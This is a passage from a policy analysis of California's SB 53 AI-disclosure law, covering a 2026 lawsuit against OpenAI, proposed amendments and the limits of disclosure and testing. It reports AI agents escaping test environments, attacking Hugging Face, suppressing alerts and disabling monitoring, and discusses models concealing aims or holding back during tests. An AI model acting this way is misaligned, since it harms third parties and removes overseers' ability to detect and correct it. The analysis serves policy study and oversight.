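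Public nuisance is a harder fit because it requires a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, and the July attack hit one company. The state answers that the danger continues. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta's office argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". There is some precedent for using nuisance law against a company that knew of a danger. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld much of an order requiring former lead paint manufacturers to pay to remove the hazard from homes, because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. This may be why Bonta's complaint puts so much weight on what OpenAI knew.

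Johnson and Xinhua do not mention a claim under SB 53, and neither does Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The state seeks its civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, though a breach of SB 53 could still help show that a practice was unlawful.

If the first state to regulate frontier models has to rely on older laws after its first serious incident, that suggests SB 53 covers little. But the state also has a tactical reason to use the Unfair Competition Law: it can seek an injunction without arguing about which of OpenAI's two documents was binding or whether the risk was catastrophic, as it would have to under SB 53.

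#### Remedies and OpenAI's reply

Besides the penalties, the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance, restitution of any money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of profits. The penalties would be trivial if a court counted each loss of control once. At $2,500 each, eighty violations by each of the two defendants would cost $400,000 in total. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading communication, as a court did in the Johnson & Johnson case.

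An injunction could change much more, because a judge could order OpenAI to monitor every test of hacking agents or to run those tests only on computers with no internet connection. Such an order would be the kind of binding safety requirement that SB 53 leaves out, though it would apply to only one company and come from a judge with little experience of AI.

Boone reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI would continue to work with the Attorney General's office.

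OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is fair as a matter of policy, because similar incidents happened elsewhere, but it is a weak legal defence, because other companies' failures do not make a practice lawful. The independent review does not rebut the central allegation either, since the reviewers had agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards. The new precautions are relevant to whether an injunction is still necessary, but the state can cite OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

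Bonta has another source of leverage. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he secured concessions during the company's restructuring a year earlier, including a promise to prioritise safety. On its own, a promise this general would be hard to enforce against a particular test.

Four days before the state sued, a group of non-profits brought a broader case under the Unfair Competition Law against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that none of these companies has a reliable way to control its systems. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property. The non-profits are also challenging the development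 of frontier models in general, and a judge would probably find it easier to order better monitoring at one company than to decide whether a whole industry may continue.

### Attempts to change SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) calls OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to do so. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, to keep models from getting around a company's internal controls.

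A duty to monitor would go beyond transparency, because SB 53 currently requires no particular mitigation. It would have addressed the main failure in July. The law would still need to set a standard for the monitoring, or a developer could comply with a system that misses most of what its agents do.

OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face meets this definition. An attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure would not, unless it also exposed another party's confidential information. Yet a model that can take over its developer's systems may be more dangerous than one that steals test answers. The definition would also exclude agents that vandalised a public website without taking any data.

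OpenAI published the request only ten days before the legislature's session ended on 31 August, and after lawmakers had held their hearing on the intrusion on 10 August. On 3 September, when it was too late to pass a bill in California, Wiener and other legislators, including Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, called for frontier companies to slow down development.

Newsom's office told critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly true, because the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations do not cover new kinds of reportable incident.

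California passed two bills on outside checks of AI in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) says they create a state-recognised framework for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations, and that such audits "may become" a more important part of compliance. This framework is much weaker than the compulsory yearly audit in SB 1047, although a developer that passed a serious outside check could use the result as evidence of care in a negligence case.

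No amendment to SB 53's incident definitions appears to have become law by early December. The legislature's next two-year session opens on 7 December 2026.

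## What disclosure alone can secure

Unless the California Legislature amends SB 53, the state will depend mainly on publicity to make developers careful. The legislature wrote in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust".

Publishing a plan has an effect only if someone reads it and acts on it, or if the company starts to expect that someone will. The reader could be a customer, investor, competitor, employee or public official. Writing the plan could also change the company from within, if managers find problems when they put their procedures on paper. Any of these routes fails if the information is wrong, if readers can't compare it with anything or don't understand it, or if those who understand it have no power to act.

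### Customers and investors

Restaurant hygiene grades are the favourite example of disclosure that works. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display an A, B or C in the window after each inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, studied restaurants before and after the change and compared illness in the county with illness in the rest of California. It found that inspection scores rose, diners began to favour cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

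*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, used more hospital data and a second set of illness records, and found no good evidence that the grades caused the fall in illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness there would have fallen anyway. It fell similarly in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Ho's earlier paper, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and in New York a good score was a poor predictor of how clean the restaurant would be later.

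Restaurant grades have advantages that SB 53 lacks. A public inspector assigns a single letter, and the diners who read it are the people who might get ill, and they can eat elsewhere. Under SB 53, a developer reports on itself in a technical document, and most of the people whom a pandemic or large cyberattack would hurt are not deciding whether to buy its product. A hospital might ask whether a model leaks patient data, but it has much less reason to ask whether the model helps strangers make pathogens.

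Investors can react quickly to bad news. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) examined share prices on the day in 1989 when the US government first published factories' toxic releases. Companies that reported releases lost $4.1 million in value on average. But investors had reason to worry about clean-up bills and lawsuits that the companies would have to pay for. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so if a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion in damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth of it. A report that a model has crossed a hacking threshold is also evidence that the model is unusually capable, so some investors may pay more for the shares.

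In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued against relying on readers because people mostly ignore what companies must tell them or can't use it, citing research on subjects as different as loans and medical consent. They think lawmakers keep requiring disclosure anyway because it costs the government little and hardly anyone opposes it.

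This critique applies to SB 53 for ordinary customers, but it is weaker for specialists, who read such documents closely. The Midas Project took only days to compare the GPT-5.3-Codex system card with OpenAI's policy and allege a violation. Specialists can understand and publicise a problem, but they can't make the company fix it.

### Comparison with rivals

The US Toxics Release Inventory is a better comparison, because pollution mostly harms people who are not the polluter's customers. Congress created the inventory in 1986, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Each year, factories above certain size and usage thresholds report how many pounds of each listed chemical they released. The inventory sets no limit on those releases, yet the reported total fell by nearly half in about a decade. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) followed the 40 companies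 whose shares had fallen most when the figures came out, and found that they later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

Some of the reported fall may not have been real. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), by Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, compared factories' reports on 12 chemicals with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always show up in the air. For lead and nitric acid, the reported numbers also lacked a statistical pattern found in the monitor readings. *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), by the economist Lori Bennear, estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts might reflect factories that had fallen below the reporting threshold and stopped reporting. Other pollution rules were also tightening in those years, and the inventory covered the whole country, so researchers had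 no unaffected states for comparison.

Even with these doubts, the inventory let the public compare factories, because a pound of lead meant the same thing in every report. SB 53 doesn't provide comparable figures, because each AI developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own tests. A developer with a very high threshold will report fewer crossings than a cautious rival and may look safer. Outsiders have tried to compare developers by scoring their frameworks, but the scores measure commitments more than results.

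Progress is also harder to see when the harm is rare. A factory's neighbours can see every year whether its releases have gone down, but a developer that goes five years without a catastrophe may be careful or lucky. A developer with a 1% annual risk of catastrophe has a 95% chance of five clean years, and one with a 5% risk still has a 77% chance. The inventory had the same limitation. Congress created it after the Bhopal disaster, but a factory's yearly total is little help in estimating the chance of another.

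Comparison can also push companies in the wrong direction. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how much of their computing power goes to models used internally, but warn that news of a large shift could make competitors speed up their own automated research. They suggest publishing only rough summaries or giving the figures to regulators in confidence. They also expect some companies to improve their practices to look like the best in the field. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the disclosure concerns a safeguard or a capability.

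### Employees with a written standard

SB 53 has done more for employees than for customers. California has long protected employees who report violations of the law, but before 2026 a company did not necessarily break the law by ignoring its own safety policy. Under SB 53, a large developer that ignores its framework does break the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the state's general labour law therefore protects any employee, whatever their job, who has reasonable cause to believe this has happened and reports it to a government agency or a superior.

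SB 53 lets safety staff report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, and the general whistleblower law covers other employees. The San Francisco Public Press understated this protection by describing it as covering only employees in narrow safety roles and only after harm has occurred. But the protection depends a lot on what the person wants to report.

| Who reports | The company skipped a test its framework promised | The company followed its framework, but the framework is reckless |
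|---|---|---|
| Product engineer | Protected | Not protected, unless the company broke some other law |
| Member of the safety team | Protected | Protected if the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic |
| Outside tester | Not protected | Not protected |

The right-hand column matters most at a company whose framework makes few promises, because employees there have few broken ones to report. A safety researcher there would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger could reach SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. LawAI worries that employees will stay silent because nobody can confidently calculate the likely harm.

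SB 53 gives employees who suffer retaliation some help. Once a covered employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can also grant a temporary order while the case continues. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for these companies. LawAI expects that employees could also sue for damages, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the remedies are unclear enough to cause long litigation.

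It is also unclear what officials could do with a report. The Attorney General can act against a company that breaks a promise, but LawAI finds no clear mandate for him to intervene when a company creates a danger without breaking the law, and no clear power for OES to make a company change its behaviour. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* adds that a developer need not update its published assessment when it discovers a new risk. SB 53 also does not explicitly protect employees who go to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

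Employees therefore come closest to meeting all the conditions when the framework contains a specific promise. They can have accurate information, they understand it, and they can compare it with the promise. An official can then sue. If the promise is vague or missing, an employee can know exactly what is wrong and still have no one to tell who can stop it.

### Officials who learn enough to legislate

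Supporters of SB 53 can point to 18 September 2026, when Newsom ordered state agencies to develop stronger safety plans after a series of incidents with rogue models. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

The recommendations followed on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and report more incidents. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

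These proposals would remove much of the discretion SB 53 leaves developers, but they are not yet law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

Officials seem to have learned enough to propose stricter rules, but mostly from events and voluntary announcements, and only partly because of SB 53. The governor's office justified the proposals by citing dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. The best known of these incidents became public because Hugging Face and OpenAI announced it.

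Legislators could learn more in future from reports made under SB 53. The statute lets OES and the Attorney General pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies. Oddly, it does not list developers' summaries of risk from internal use among the documents they may share, and OES must restrict access to those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Legislators drafting a rule on internal use might therefore never see the documents most relevant to it.

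Learning from reports also works better for common harms than for catastrophes. A legislature can study a hundred car crashes before requiring seat belts, but few people would accept waiting for several engineered pandemics before regulating. Aviation partly solves this problem by collecting reports of near misses. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send them confidentially to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. SB 53 also has a confidential channel, but three of the four kinds of incident it makes reportable require actual harm, so most near misses don't qualify.

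Even a well-informed legislature is slow to act. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that faster action needs a two-thirds vote, a budget bill or emergency powers. Under the two auditing laws that California passed in 2026, the state must publish its criteria for recognising independent verifiers by May 2027, and the register of auditors does not start until 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited.

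### Managers who have to write things down

The best evidence for SB 53's approach comes from rules that required factories to plan. From the late 1980s, some American states required plants to study how they used toxic chemicals and write a plan for using or releasing less. The rules generally did not require plants to meet a particular target. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared about 31,000 manufacturing plants inside and outside the 14 states with such rules. Releases fell by nearly 30% more where the rules applied, and the difference lasted for about six years.

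States chose whether to adopt these rules, so the ones that did may have differed in other ways. Bennear reduced this problem by following the same plants over time, but she had to use the factories' own reports to the Toxics Release Inventory, which have the weaknesses described above. The result is still plausible. Chemicals that leave through a chimney cost money, and a manager who has to trace them may find cheap ways to waste less. Plants may also have found the easy savings first, which would explain why the effect faded.

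Some AI safeguards work in a similar way. A developer wants to know whether its agents can disable alerts or damage its own systems, so a manager who discovers that nobody monitors certain training runs has good reason to fix that. The company's interests diverge from the public's when following the plan could mean delaying a profitable release. None of the planning rules in Bennear's study required a factory to stop selling its main product.

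The largest developers had also written much of their plans before SB 53 required them. If writing down procedures reveals problems, these companies had already gained some of that benefit. The headings on internal use and governance may have led them to consider new questions, but OpenAI still had gaps in its monitoring despite having a written policy on safeguards.

Outsiders can find weaknesses that a planning exercise misses. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of the testing group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several previously unknown weaknesses. They also cite research suggesting that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. SB 53 requires neither such an attack nor an audit, so managers can write a sensible plan without learning whether it works.

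### What outsiders can check

In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that to make "trust but verify" work, California must strengthen the network of people and organisations that can test and assess models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also considered basic choices about SB 53 unsettled, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

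This assessment is favorable to SB 53, and some of its contributors have a stake in the approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, helped lead the governor's working group and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works at OES, and one of the advisers is now at OpenAI. The assessment's list of missing pieces is more persuasive because it comes from a sympathetic source.

The claim that the approach empowers public bodies to verify what companies say is less convincing. OES reviews incident reports and the Attorney General can sue, but SB 53 gives neither the right to test a model or inspect a company's monitoring. The Attorney General has to rely on other laws to demand documents. For now, California mostly has to trust what companies say, and it still has to build a way to verify it.

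#### Tests that cannot prove an absence

Better access would still leave a scientific problem. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks a hidden aim. A model that breaks into a well-protected practice network clearly has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the skill, the testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have held back. Similarly, a model that hides an aim throughout a test produces the same results as one without that aim.

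Seth and Sankarapu graded laws and policies by whether independent testers have enough access to check the claims involved. Of the seven main examples, only SB 53 received the worst grade. This is somewhat unfair, because SB 53 asks developers to summarise their assessments, not to prove that a model has no hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu also list civil penalties among the provisions that legislators dropped after SB 1047, although SB 53 has them too. They are still right that a truthful report that testing found no deception is not evidence that the model can't deceive, though many readers will treat it as such evidence.

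One possible answer is to look inside the model with a *linear probe*, a simple detector trained to read a model's internal activity while it works. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, then among a million responses the probes would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones. A company could use the probes to decide what to investigate, but a flag alone would be weak evidence of deception.

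Outside testers would also need access to the model's weights or internal activity, which SB 53 does not give them. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which testers repeat the developer's measurements on secure computers that keep the weights secret. They think this is practical for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters but not yet for the largest models, which SB 53 covers. They accept that internal evidence could prove as misleading as behavioural tests, and suggest combining several methods. If that also fails, they would have lawmakers ask for more modest claims.

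California could act on part of this argument immediately by requiring transparency reports to distinguish "our tests found no sign of this" from "the model cannot do this", and to give the evidence for any claim of the second kind. This would not require access to model weights or new science.

#### What remains hidden inside the company

Outsiders know least about models that a developer uses itself. Besides the degree of human oversight, Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose such basic facts as:

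- which tasks the models do, and whether these include training or evaluating other models;
- which uses the company forbids, such as letting a model change its own weights;
- roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are;
- how the models' abilities differ from those of the models on sale;
- what the company will do if a model behaves in a worrying way.

A developer's confidential summaries to OES could omit all of these.

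Some secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a company monitors its models would help thieves, and perhaps the models themselves, avoid the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only general summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outside experts. The proposal is sensible but untested, and it would improve safety only if the recipients can judge the details and act on them.

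### Disclosure as a first step

The best argument for SB 53 is that legislators in 2025 knew too little to write good tests into law, and a bad test could have encouraged companies to train models to pass it. A duty to disclose is easier to correct than a required test, and in the meantime it creates a dated record that employees, courts and later legislatures can use.

A disclosure law was also what California could pass. Newsom had vetoed the stricter bill, but 14 months after signing SB 53 he proposed state-set standards. If the alternative in 2025 was no law, SB 53 looks like a good compromise.

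Critics can argue that a law meant to produce evidence should be good at producing it. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report most near misses, allows short summaries of test results and keeps information on internal use of models from the public. Scientific uncertainty doesn't make these limits necessary. Legislators could have required companies to disclose how many attempts they gave a model on a biology test without knowing what the pass mark should be.

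Disclosure is a first step that needs a follow-up, but SB 53 sets no date by which it must lead to a standard. The proposals of November 2026 followed a serious and embarrassing break-in, and nobody can say whether they would exist if the agents had stayed in their test environment.

### False comfort

Critics can argue that a weak law is sometimes worse than none. The public hears that California regulates frontier AI and assumes that someone has checked the models. Companies can truthfully call themselves compliant, which sounds like "safe". Legislators move on. Newsom's 2024 warning that SB 1047 could create a false sense of security applies better to SB 53, because SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and requires less of developers.

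Ho's study of restaurant grades shows how this can happen with much simpler information. A diner in San Diego who saw an A could reasonably have thought the restaurant was cleaner than most, but nearly all restaurants there had an A. New York's inspectors also resolved disputes over grades in time they could have spent on more serious hazards. An AI company's safety staff could likewise end up polishing reports when they should be testing models.

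Events since January 2026 count against the strongest version of this argument, because SB 53 did not make the public or officials complacent. Watchdogs used the published documents to accuse OpenAI of violations, OpenAI asked for a tougher law, and the governor proposed one. Without SB 53, critics would have had fewer documents and no law to accuse anyone of breaking.

But these events do not show that the comfort was harmless. People who had relied on OpenAI's published commitments were too confident, since those commitments did not prevent the July intrusion. False comfort is most dangerous in a quiet year, when a company's reports look reassuring and nothing has happened to make anyone question them. SB 53 is defensible as a way to gather evidence, as long as nobody treats compliance as evidence that a model is safe.

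### What disclosure can and cannot do

With disclosure alone, backed by SB 53's penalties for broken promises and false statements, California can secure:

- a public, dated record of what each large developer has promised and when it changed its mind;
- a written standard that employees can use to report a broken promise;
- grounds for the Attorney General to sue if someone discovers a broken promise or a misleading statement;
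- better material for researchers, journalists and legislators who want stricter rules.

It needs independent verification as well to secure:

- confidence that test results are accurate and that testers tried hard enough;
- fair comparisons between companies, which also require common measures;
- good evidence that safeguards work inside the company as well as on paper;
- early warning of problems that a developer has missed or would prefer not to report.

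Disclosure cannot secure:

- a minimum level of safety, because a developer can accurately describe weak precautions;
- proof that a model has no hidden ability or aim, which outside testers can't yet provide either;
- a chance for officials to object before a model goes on sale;
- a halt to a release that a developer has honestly disclosed and chosen to make, unless its own framework forbids it.
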